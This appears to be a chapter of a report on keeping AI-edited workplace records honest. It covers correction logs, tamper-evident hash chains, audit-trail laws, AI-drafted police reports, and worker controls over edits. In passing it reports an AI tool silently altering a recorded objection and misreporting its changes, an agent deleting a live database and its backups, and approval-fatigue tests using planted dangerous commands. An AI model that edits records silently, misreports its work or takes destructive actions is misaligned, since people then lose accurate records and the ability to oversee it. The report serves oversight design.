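The reason for a change is the least dependable field in a correction log. A person who approves a change can explain it, but an AI tool's explanation may be no more reliable than the Replit agent's "confession", and leaving the field blank is better than recording an invented reason.

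Memory is a poor substitute for a log, even for the people who made the changes. *Who Asked for This?* (Xiao, 2026) cites an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which people misremembered, after one week, whether ideas and text were their own or the AI's. They did worst when both had worked on the text, which is how most AI-assisted minutes are written.

### InkSync

Chatbots usually return a whole new draft, so the author has to find the differences. *Beyond the Chat* (Laban, Vig and colleagues, 2023) presents an early solution, a text editor called InkSync in which the language model returns a list of edits instead. Each edit gives the exact passage to replace, its replacement, the part of the program that suggested it, and a 1 or 0 for whether it adds new information. InkSync discards the edit if the passage doesn't appear in the draft.

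InkSync changes the page only by carrying out edits that the AI has listed and the author has accepted, so the AI can't conceal an edit by leaving it off the list.

InkSync then deals with errors in three stages:

1. Warn. An edit that adds information appears with a notice that the information is unverified.
2. Verify. The author can ask for suggested web searches, and mark the edit as verified, incorrect or not sure before accepting or dismissing it.
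3. Audit. Later, the author or somebody else opens a view that highlights all the AI text still in the document, in yellow where it added information and in grey where it didn't, and checks it passage by passage.

In the study of these stages, 35 people customised sales emails for an invented travel agency. The destinations were Madagascar, Jordan and Malaysia, which the researchers expected US participants to know little about. The researchers instructed the model to put subtle factual errors in every other reply. Each participant edited one email without the warnings and searches and one with them, then audited an email that a participant had already edited.

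| Average per editing session | Without warnings and searches | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Inaccurate edits suggested | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Inaccurate edits accepted | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| Share kept out of the email | 23.4% | 43.5% |

Warnings and searches nearly doubled the share of errors that people kept out, but more than half of all errors still got through. The paper's introduction says verification cut accepted errors by 44%, although the averages above imply a cut of about a quarter. When an audit followed, editors and auditors together prevented or detected 73% of the errors, so the auditors found roughly half of those the editors had let in.

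These results may overstate how well employees would check meeting minutes. Participants took an average of 44 seconds to verify an edit because they could search the web for facts such as whether a zoo in Malaysia is still open, but an employee can't look up what Ruth said in March that way. About half of the suggestions in the study were also wrong, which gave participants more reason to stay alert than an employee who sees one error a month.

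The warning has its own weakness, because the model that writes an edit also decides whether that edit adds information. Laban, Vig and their co-authors labelled 200 edits by hand and agreed with the model on 97.5% of them. But under the model's instructions, rephrasing a fact already in the document didn't count as adding information. A model that turned Ruth's objection into an agreement while tidying the paragraph might well class the change as rephrasing, and no warning would appear.

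### Tying each change to a request

Later designs are meant to keep the request along with the change. *The HaLLMark Effect* (2023) describes an editor that stores a writer's prompts and reports how much of the text AI wrote, partly to help writers meet publishers' disclosure policies. *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) describes a system that shows writers where text comes from while they decide whether to use it. The paper acknowledges that the system leaves no lasting trace in the finished document, and proposes a revision history that separates people's own edits from AI text they accepted.

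The most complete recent design is Xiao's Reactant, released in September 2026. An author types a request into the document beside the passage it concerns, such as an instruction to shorten a paragraph, and an AI agent carries out the requests one at a time. For each request:

1. Reactant stores the exact wording of the request and the document as it stood.
2. The agent edits a copy and submits a list of what it added, deleted and reworded.
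3. Reactant checks the list against both versions. The listed changes, together with the unchanged text, must reproduce the new version exactly.
4. If they do, Reactant installs the new version and files the request, both versions and the list together.

The third step would have caught the false list in Ruth's case, because a list that mentioned only the finished task wouldn't reproduce a page on which the June sentence had also changed. Xiao cautions that the agent's list would still pass the check even if the agent had misunderstood the request or written something false.

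A log like this also has gaps. Xiao used Reactant to write the paper about it, and the introduction went through 62 recorded states. One is the starting text, 38 came from AI requests, and the other 23 are changes that somebody made outside Reactant by typing or pasting. Reactant has no request on record for those 23, but it labels them as unexplained, so a reader can see where the gaps are.

Three academic researchers used Reactant for more than four months, each making at least 100 requests. One of them was puzzled by a passage in a paper written with a student. The log showed that the student had given the AI a vague instruction, which had also led it to change a second file. The charity would want to be able to make this kind of discovery from its own log. However, the accounts come from informal conversations with Xiao's colleagues, and no one compared the log with an ordinary version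 history.

### How a hash chain works

People can alter a log just as they can alter meeting minutes. Whoever keeps the log may also have a stake in a dispute, as Fujitsu did when its logs became evidence about its own software. A tamper-evident log lets others detect changes to old entries, though it doesn't prevent them.

A hash chain relies on a hash function, which turns any text into a short value of fixed length. With a good function such as SHA-256, changing a single letter gives a completely different value, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same value. Each entry's hash in the chain covers that entry's text and the previous entry's hash.

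A toy version is easy to check by hand. Each entry's hash comes from multiplying the previous hash by 7, adding the number of letters in the entry, and keeping the last two digits. The first entry uses 0 as the previous hash. Suppose somebody changes "objected" to "agreed" in entry 2, which reduces its letter count from 25 to 23.

| Log entry | Letters | Original hash | Hash after the change to entry 2 |
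|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minutes approved | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| 2. Ruth objected to the June date | 25 | 30 | 28 |
| 3. Task closed | 10 | 20 | 06 |

Nobody touched entry 3, but its hash has changed because it depends on the hash of entry 2. In a longer log, every later hash would change too. (The toy function only counts letters, so it would miss a change from "objected" to "rejected". A real one wouldn't.)

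If the forger alters the text but leaves the stored hashes unchanged, anyone who recalculates them will find that entry 2 doesn't match. But a forger who holds the whole log can recalculate them too, replacing 30 with 28 and 20 with 06, which makes the false log consistent. The chain alone therefore gives little protection against the person who runs it.

An outsider can close this gap by keeping a copy of the hash. Suppose the charity emails the latest hash to its accountant every Friday, and one Friday that hash is 20. If the log later gives 06 for the same entry, somebody has changed the log since then. The accountant doesn't need to see the minutes, which helps keep any details about tenants private. A forger can still rewrite entries made since the last email without being detected, so a daily email would leave fewer entries exposed than a weekly one.

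*Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) describes a general version of this arrangement. Crosby and Wallach assume that nobody can trust the logger, the party that holds the log, and that outside auditors keep it honest. The logger must be able to prove that a particular event is still in the log and that the current log is consistent with what auditors saw before.

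With a simple hash chain, proving that a record is unaltered can mean recalculating the hash of every entry added since. Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree, so the work grows with the logarithm of the number of entries, reaching about 20 steps for a million entries. In their own benchmarks, the system handled more than 8,000 audits a second.

Crosby and Wallach explain in their slides that the guarantee covers events logged before the logger became dishonest. If the vendor of the minutes tool became dishonest in May, it could write false entries from then on, but an auditor would be able to detect any change to the March entries. The hash in the accountant's inbox gives no protection unless someone checks the log against it.

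Two papers from September 2026 apply these ideas to AI agents. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) links entries by hash and stores proof of them on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. It explicitly doesn't aim for completeness, so it can show that recorded events are intact but not that the agent recorded everything it did. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that people still have to trust the operator if the operator keeps its own log. It also accepts that timestamping services or public logs can serve a similar purpose to a blockchain, so a small charity could probably use its accountant instead.

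A perfect log can also preserve a false record. If the tool had misreported Ruth on the first evening, the chain would have preserved the false sentence, and the accountant's hash would have shown that nobody had altered it. An "unaltered" stamp could even make things worse for Owen if he took it to mean "accurate".

### Rules that require an audit trail

Some industries have long had to keep a trail of changes, and newer laws ask for one where AI is involved.

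| Rule | Records it covers | What it requires | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 CFR Part 11 (US) | Electronic records that drug makers and others keep under Food and Drug Administration rules | Time-stamped trails of who created, changed or deleted what, with earlier information still visible | In force since 1997 |
| Article 12, EU AI Act | Logs of high-risk AI systems | Automatic recording of events over the system's lifetime | Postponed to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
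| SB 524 (California) | Police reports that officers draft with AI | The AI's first draft, the user's identity and the footage behind the report | In force since January 2026 |

Part 11 comes closest to what Ruth needs. As published in the eCFR, the US government's online code of regulations, it states that "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information." Under that rule, her objection would have stayed visible beside the new sentence. But the rule doesn't require firms to record the instruction or the reason behind a change. Buta, writing for a professional body in the pharmaceutical industry, says that many teams also treat it as a checkbox for logging who changed what and when, and that inspectors who look further soon find gaps.

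Article 12, by contrast, concerns events that help people spot risks and monitor how a system operates, so a compliant log could record that the tool ran on 6 May without storing either version of the sentence. None of the three rules requires anyone to give a hash to an outside party.

### Draft One and the missing first draft

California's law responds to products such as Draft One, which the police equipment company Axon launched in April 2024. The software transcribes the audio from an officer's body camera and drafts a report within about five minutes of an incident ending. The officer then edits and signs it. In 2025 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, criticised Draft One for not keeping the AI's original draft. Once the officer had edited the text, nobody could tell which sentences the AI had written.

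The errors can be serious. *AI is writing police reports, but studies find it doesn't save time* (Fradella and White, 2026) describes a test of Draft One that Australia's ABC News reported. The draft included a claim that someone with a hidden firearm had previously threatened a woman's life, but the officer who reviewed the footage said she had said there were no threats. The police caught this error because they were trying the tool on a past case. If such a sentence reached a signed report and the first draft was gone, a court would have trouble working out whether the software or the officer had introduced it.

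SB 524, which California's governor signed in October 2025, requires police agencies to keep the first draft of an AI-assisted report for as long as the final report, according to a press release from the bill's author on the California State Senate website. Every page must also name the AI program and state that AI helped to write the report, according to LCW's *SB 524 — Creates Recordkeeping Requirements for AI-Assisted Police Reports* (2025). A California Legislature analysis defines the first draft as the document that AI alone produced. A defence lawyer can therefore compare the AI's draft with the report the officer signed and see every passage that differs, though the two versions don't show the order of the edits or the reasons for them.

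Late changes to the bill narrowed its audit-trail requirements and, according to a later California Legislature analysis, established that a draft doesn't count as the officer's official statement. The second change seems a sensible way to make keeping drafts less risky. Without it, a lawyer could present the AI's mistakes as changes in an officer's story, and police would have a reason to prefer software that deletes drafts. It isn't clear whether Draft One now saves first drafts for police forces in other states.

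Two Arizona cases suggest what can happen when a court is told only that AI helped write a police report. ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives* reports that court commissioner Daniel Fenzel released a suspect in a drink-driving case after finding no probable cause. The trooper had disclosed help from a program called Truleo AI and stated that the report's content reflected the officer's own observations. Fenzel wrote that he couldn't meaningfully weigh the allegations without knowing what the AI had contributed. In the second case, the officer had disclosed using Draft One. Fenzel gave the narrative limited weight for the same reason, but found probable cause for some of the charges and rejected the most serious one on its facts. Other commissioners may disagree with Fenzel, but a saved first draft would have shown him much of what the AI wrote.

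Police in Phoenix are trying another safeguard in a pilot of Draft One that runs from October to December 2026. Each draft contains a deliberate error that the officer must find before signing, according to ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026). This should stop officers from signing without reading. It may not make them find unplanned errors, since an officer who has spotted the deliberate one could reasonably think the check is complete. The measures listed for the pilot include overtime and response times but not how many real errors officers miss.

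### Corrections improve beliefs and cost some trust

No experiment seems to have tested whether a correction log changes employees' trust in an AI tool. The closest good evidence comes from research on news. In *The Corrections Dilemma* (2023), Freitag, Gochee and colleagues showed 2,862 US adults a simulated Twitter feed with a false story from the Canadian broadcaster CBC about a Canadian who became an executioner for the Islamic State group. Participants then saw a second feed containing a retraction by the CBC, a message from someone else questioning the story, both, or neither, depending on their group. The study measured belief accuracy and trust in the CBC on four-point scales, and the table shows the change in each compared with people who saw neither message.

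| What people saw | Accuracy of belief | Trust in the CBC |
|---|---|---|
| The CBC's retraction | +0.86 | −0.11 |
| An outsider's doubts | +0.16 | −0.06 |
| Both, retraction first | +0.68 | −0.17 |
| Both, outsider first | +0.57 | −0.14 |

In standardised terms, the retraction improved the accuracy of people's beliefs (0.91) more than seven times as much as it reduced their trust (0.12). Among people who saw no correction, 63.3% thought the story at least somewhat accurate. The outsider's doubts lowered that share to 53.2%, and the retraction lowered it to 19.0%.

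If the same holds in an office, the charity shouldn't leave the correction to Ruth. Her colleagues might hear her doubts and still believe the minutes, as most readers still believed the story. Ruth would have an advantage over the outsider, who only raised questions, because she can say outright that the sentence is false. But an official correction on the page would probably reach more people and convince more of them.

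The result is less encouraging for employers who hope to win back trust by admitting an error. People who saw both the CBC's retraction and an outsider's doubts trusted the CBC less than those who saw only the doubts, and putting the retraction first made no measurable difference. Freitag and colleagues also describe an earlier Swedish experiment in which a minor correction, to the cost of a water park, didn't raise trust in the news either.

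However, a small loss of trust may be what the evidence warrants. The CBC had published a false story, and only the people who saw the retraction knew that. If Ruth had assumed there were no errors in the minutes, a log that reveals 20 should lower her trust. The charity needs to know whether staff then rely less on the accurate pages too, which the news experiment didn't measure. The experiment also used one unfamiliar outlet and one obscure story, and measured trust straight afterwards. Staff who saw prompt corrections every month for a year might come to trust the process more, or might decide the tool is hopeless.

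People who correct somebody else's errors can also lose other people's trust. *Studying the downstream effects of fact-checking* reports two experiments with 1,472 people in Chile, in which fact-checks reduced false beliefs but also reduced trust in the news. PsyPost's *People trust journalists less when they debunk misinformation* describes a similar result for journalists who debunk claims that readers had found plausible. Altered minutes are usually plausible too, so a colleague who keeps pointing out errors in them might become less popular. An automatic log entry would spare Ruth some of that unpopularity.

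Research on visible edit histories offers little beyond opinion so far. Nakano and colleagues suggest that showing AI's edits may make an author of descriptive text more credible, and that readers respond well to signs of human effort, but they didn't test an edit history. *Human-AI Interaction Traces as Blackout Poetry* (2026) raises the concern that tools built for auditing invite undue scrutiny of the writer, and explores displays that bring out the writer's creativity instead. That approach may suit poetry, but people who act on meeting minutes need to know what changed, even if it reflects badly on the writer.

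### If few people read the log

Correction logs may not be worth the effort if employees don't open them. More than half of the employees surveyed about the HR search tool said they never or rarely opened the sources behind an answer, and a list of edits is less interesting to read than a source such as a leave policy.

Suppose each of the charity's ten staff has a 5% chance of reading any given entry. The chance that at least one of them reads it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. Most of them couldn't recognise the error, though. If only three remember what Ruth said in March, the chance that at least one of those three reads the entry is 14%.

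The objection is strong if employees have to check the log themselves, but much weaker if the software sends each entry to the people it names. A single message saying that a sentence about her had changed would let Ruth spot the problem the same day. The software could also notify everyone who had opened the old page, so that Owen would hear of a correction before the contractors arrived. Giving one person the job of auditing also helps. The InkSync auditors found about half of the remaining errors in texts they hadn't written, but they had instructions to check every AI passage and five minutes set aside to do it.

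A log that nobody reads routinely can still matter after something goes wrong. Most of the drafts that California now requires will go unread, but one could determine what a court believes in a contested case.

### If managers use the log to watch staff

The fields that explain an edit also reveal information about the people who made it. A full log shows what each employee asked the AI to do, how often, at what time and how skillfully. In the Reactant example, a senior researcher who was trying to understand a passage read a student's instructions and found one too vague. This seems to have done no harm, but a manager could use the same entries to rank staff by how much they rely on AI.

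Employees who expect heavy monitoring could work around the log. They might draft in a private chatbot and paste in the result, which would appear in Reactant as another change without a request. The charity could therefore end up with a less complete log than it would have under lighter monitoring.

Leaving out people's names would protect them but would also remove the evidence that distinguishes an approved change from an accident. It is probably better to keep the names and restrict how people can use them. The charity could let anyone see the old text, the new text and whether a person approved the change, and open the instructions only when somebody disputes an entry. It could also promise staff in writing not to use the log to assess their performance. Staff would have more reason to believe this if the log also recorded each time a manager opened it.

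## Giving workers control over what the tool changes

A correction log could have shown Ruth what the tool did to her objection in May, but she would have needed some control over the tool to stop the change or put her words back. An employer can offer four kinds of control, and each depends on something different.

| Control | Example at the charity | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusting an output | Ruth rewrites a line of the draft minutes before the chair files them | She knows that the line is wrong |
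| Approving an edit | The tool proposes a new sentence about June, and the page stays as it is until the chair accepts | The chair reads the proposal |
| Undoing an edit | Ruth restores the March wording | Somebody notices the edit, and the old wording still exists |
| Refusing the tool | The team takes its own minutes, or switches off updates to old pages | The employer allows it, and there is another way to do the work |

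Nobody seems to have compared the four on workplace records. The evidence on adjusting comes mostly from forecasting, and the evidence on approval comes mostly from people who write software with AI agents.

### Adjusting a forecast by two percentiles

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, who documented algorithm aversion, also looked for a way to reduce it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016; published in a journal in 2018), they asked people to forecast real high-school students' percentile scores on a maths test. A statistical model made forecasts from the same nine facts about each student, and the researchers told participants that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Most participants then chose whether to use the model's forecasts or only their own, and earned more for smaller errors. The groups differed in how much they could change the model's forecasts if they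 chose to use them.

| Experiment | Permitted changes to the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (288 people in a laboratory) | None | 32% |
| | Any change to 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 76% |
| 2 (816 people online) | None | 47% |
| | Up to 10 percentiles on each | 71% |
| | Up to 5 percentiles on each | 71% |
| | Up to 2 percentiles on each | 68% |

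People allowed to adjust the model's forecasts by up to 2 percentiles changed them by only 1.33 on average, and even the full 2 could hardly correct a forecast that is off by 17.5. They seem to have wanted some say in the result, but not necessarily much. People want this say over human forecasts too. In a further experiment, permission to adjust the forecasts raised the share of people who would use another person's from 21% to 41%, and the share who would use the model's from 46% to 69%.

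People who could adjust the model made smaller errors than people who couldn't, mainly because more of them used it. A third experiment, with 818 people, tested whether participants would keep using the model after learning how far off their first ten forecasts had been. More than 80% of each group chose to use it in some way for the next ten forecasts.

| Method chosen for the last ten forecasts | Average error, in percentiles |
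|---|---|
| The model, with changes of up to 10 percentiles | 17.9 |
| The model alone | 18.2 |
| The model, with any changes | 20.3 |
| Own forecasts alone | 24.5 |

The difference between the top two rows could easily be due to chance. People picked their own method, so the table partly reflects differences between the people who chose each one. But the researchers randomly assigned people to be offered either limited or unlimited changes, and those offered limited changes also did better as a group.

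That doesn't mean the charity should limit what Ruth can correct. A limit helped in these experiments because participants knew nothing that the model didn't, so their larger changes mostly added errors. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments can improve a forecast when people have important information that the algorithm lacks. Ruth has such information because she remembers what she said. If the software let her fix spellings but not the wording of decisions, she might feel more in control even though the false sentence remained.

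### Explaining the model instead

Employers may expect explaining a tool to cost less than letting staff change its output. Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, tested both with 280 online participants, who predicted hourly demand for rental bikes from the time and the weather. One group had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not use them at all. A second group could adjust each forecast by up to 50 bikes, and a third could use the forecasts however they liked. About half the participants also saw graphs of how each factor, such as temperature, raised or lowered the model's forecast.

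People were again clearly more likely to choose the model when they could adjust its forecasts. Of those who could change the forecasts by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% chose the model, compared with 51.1% of those who couldn't change them. The graphs made almost no difference to this choice (63.9% chose the model with them and 60.2% without). The average error was 128 bikes with no adjustment, 110 with limited adjustment and 100 with free use. People who saw the graphs were off by an average of 109 bikes and the others by 116, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Bohlen and colleagues calculate that a reliable test of an effect that small would need about 1,300 people.

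Participants saw the graphs only at the start, and the graphs described the model in general rather than any particular forecast. The result is therefore evidence against relying on a single briefing about how the minutes tool works. It is weaker evidence about help with a specific line, such as a link to the matching moment in a recording.

### When people use a tool more but correct it no better

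A sceptic could reply that these experiments mostly measure how comfortable people feel using the model. Letting people change a forecast slightly made them much more willing to use the model but barely changed its errors. On this view, a "suggest a correction" button would get Ruth's colleagues to use the minutes again without making the minutes any more accurate.

Dietvorst and colleagues concede that participants often made the model's forecasts worse by adjusting them. They argue that allowing adjustments is still worthwhile because people who ignored the model did even worse. This argument holds as long as the tool is better than the alternative. The table shows an invented choice between AI minutes and handwritten notes, using the shares of participants who used the tool in their second experiment (47% and 70%) and assuming that staff adjustments correct nothing.

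| Share of records with errors | All records with errors, no adjusting | All records with errors, slight adjusting |
|---|---|---|
| AI minutes 5%, handwritten notes 13.7% | 9.6% | 7.6% |
| AI minutes 13.7%, handwritten notes 5% | 9.1% | 11.1% |

The same increase in use helps in the first row and does harm in the second.

In *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024), 292 participants, many of them students in Zurich, forecast the same kind of test scores with help from either a statistical model or another person. The two sources were about equally accurate, and participants knew it. Participants chose the model 66% of the time when they had to accept the source's estimate unchanged. When they could adjust the estimate, that share rose by 7 percentage points, and they felt more confident in their answers. But their adjustments made the forecasts slightly less accurate overall,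 raising the average error from 17.4 to 18.0 percentiles.

Participants were also slightly less likely to change the estimates that most needed correcting. They changed 60% of the estimates that were wrong by 26 percentiles or more, and 64% of the rest. When they did change a very wrong estimate, they moved it by less than they moved the others (9.6 percentiles compared with 11.3).

They had little chance of doing better, because they saw the same facts as the model and never learned which estimates were wrong. Owen has a similar problem with the March minutes. If he could edit them, he might change a true line about the boiler and leave the false one about June. The sceptic's objection is therefore strong for readers who missed the meeting but much weaker for those who attended. The charity would do better to let attendees edit the minutes freely and give everyone else an easy way to ask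 an attendee about a line.

### Approving without reading

Approval protects a record only if the person approving reads the proposed change, though it looks safer than adjustment because nothing changes until somebody agrees. The best recent figures on approval come from Claude Code, an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes software and runs commands on a programmer's computer. In manual mode, it requests permission before acting, and users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

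That figure alone doesn't show that people have stopped reading, since most of the commands are probably harmless. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the problem approval fatigue.

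An automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands, and Anthropic used the result to justify making that check the default. The company has an interest in the conclusion, and the testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, accepts that constant requests make people click without thinking, but points out that the automatic check misses 11% of the dangerous commands.

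Experience changes how people supervise an agent. The Decoder, a news site, reports figures from an earlier Anthropic study in which new users let Claude Code run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while people with roughly 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That can work for software, where a mistake often makes a program fail visibly, but an experienced reader of altered minutes gets no such signal to step in.

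High approval rates also occur outside programming. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a system in Catalonia that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Officials see its assessment before pressing one button to validate it or another to modify it. They agree with it 96.8% of the time. The paper suggests that people may go along with such a system more easily because they never have to state their own judgement. The chair could avoid this by writing a line on each disputed decision before she opens the tool's version.

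If the chair is as inattentive as the average tester, we can estimate how much this weak approval is worth from the charity's expected loss of about £27 per unchecked record.

1. If she catches 13.6% of the wrong edits, the loss falls to about £24.
2. Her approval is therefore worth having if it takes less than £3.70 of her time.
3. If colleagues see that she has approved a page and skip their own £5 check, the charity saves £5 and exposes itself to that £24 loss.

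A stamp that reads "approved" could thus do more harm than her reading does good.

People seem to check more carefully when the requests are fewer and more important. Claude Code can also present a plan for a whole piece of work, and users reject 39% of those plans. Some users have probably changed their minds about what they want, so the figure doesn't prove that they find errors. It still supports asking the chair about one altered decision rather than about every ticked-off task. The software would need a simple rule for picking out such changes, such as flagging any new wording in a sentence that names a person on a page the team has already agreed. Such a rule doesn't rely on the AI model to judge whether its own edit is important.

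### Questions before approval

Designers can also deliberately slow down approval. A cognitive forcing function is a step that requires people to think about an AI's output before they can continue. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested two of these functions with 214 people in the UK and the US. Participants saw an AI's plan and the resulting draft for each of five writing tasks. Three of the plans contained a planted error. For example, the plan for reorganising a city council's minutes left out an essential step.

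Participants rated how ready the AI's work was, answered the questions for their group, and then rated it again and wrote feedback:

- One group picked a step of the plan and identified an assumption behind it.
- Another chose the most critical step and considered what would happen if it changed or failed.
- A third group did both exercises.
- The control group simply clicked to proceed.

In the simplest comparisons, people who answered the question about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the what-if question accepted it most often. Only the difference between these two groups was statistically significant. Neither group differed reliably from the people who just clicked to proceed, so the paper's claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is stronger than its results support.

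In a second analysis, which allowed for differences between participants and tasks, Ghosh and colleagues found the opposite. People who had answered the assumptions question had less than half the control group's odds of judging the AI's work correctly. The evidence on trust is just as fragile. The researchers treated a changed readiness rating as a sign that someone had reconsidered their trust, though the change could have been for the worse. The assumptions group changed its ratings more often than the control group did, but the difference was not reliable in the second analysis.

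A more useful clue comes from interviews with 12 other people, who, while answering the questions, often returned to source material they had skimmed or skipped. In the experiment that material was on the screen, but the chair's source is a conversation. A question such as "What does this sentence assume about Ruth?" would help her only if she remembered the meeting or had a recording.

### Undoing a loss and undoing a silent edit

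If approval misses most bad edits, an employer might let the tool act and rely on undoing its mistakes. This can fail if the tool is able to delete the backups. In April 2026, an AI agent deleted the live database that a company called PocketOS used to run its service, along with the backups. People notice a missing database almost at once, but they need an intact copy to restore it. A fairly simple remedy is to keep copies somewhere the tool has no permission to change.

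Workers can't use undo to fix a silent edit if they don't know it happened. The original March minutes might stay in the version history for a year, and nobody would restore them because the altered page looks fine.

Time matters too, because many organisations delete old copies. Suppose there is a 5% chance each week that somebody notices the altered sentence. The table shows how likely somebody is to notice it before the charity deletes the March wording.

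| How long the charity keeps old versions | Chance that somebody notices in time |
|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 19% |
| 12 weeks | 46% |
| 52 weeks | 93% |

Keeping old versions for four weeks would be enough to recover a deleted database, but to deal with silent edits, the charity should keep them for as long as people act on the record.

Even when an edit is discovered quickly, two problems remain. Restoring the whole page to its March version would also erase every legitimate update since then, so Ruth needs to reverse individual changes, which a correction log makes possible. Restoring the sentence also doesn't cancel the contractors, so somebody still has to tell Owen.

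### Refusing the tool, or part of it

Refusal is the only control that works without anyone spotting an error. Many workers can't refuse, as the subpostmasters couldn't with Horizon. Employers who take away that option may lose some goodwill. In the third forecasting experiment, people who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged were less satisfied than those who could adjust them. When both groups could later choose freely, only 12% of the first group chose the model alone, compared with 30% of the second. Part of that gap may instead be because the first group made no forecasts of their own, so they never saw how inaccurate their own forecasts would have been.

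Refusing one function is often more practical than refusing the whole tool. Call-centre staff did this informally when they ignored the emotion labels and kept the transcript. An employer can also block a function in the software itself. Anthropic designed Claude Code's automatic check never to approve certain actions, such as sending a company's code or passwords outside the company, and customers can add their own rules. The charity could add a rule that stops the minutes tool from rewriting any page more than a week old.

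The right control depends on how often a type of edit occurs, how much harm it can do and whether anyone would notice it later.

| Type of edit | Most suitable control | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Spelling, layout and finished tasks | Undo | These edits are frequent and do little harm, so constant requests would only tire people |
| A new draft of the minutes | Adjustment without limits, by people who were there | They know things that the tool doesn't |
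| A change to a decision or to someone's stated position | Approval by the person it concerns | Such changes should be rare, and later readers can't spot a false one |
| Deleting pages, old versions or backups | Refusal, by denying the tool access | Nobody may be able to undo it |

For the June sentence, that means asking Ruth rather than the chair. Ruth could reject the change in a few seconds, and she would see so few requests that she'd have little reason to click without reading. The request has to come from the software that stores the page, not from the AI model, because a tool that can write to the page directly could change the sentence without asking her.
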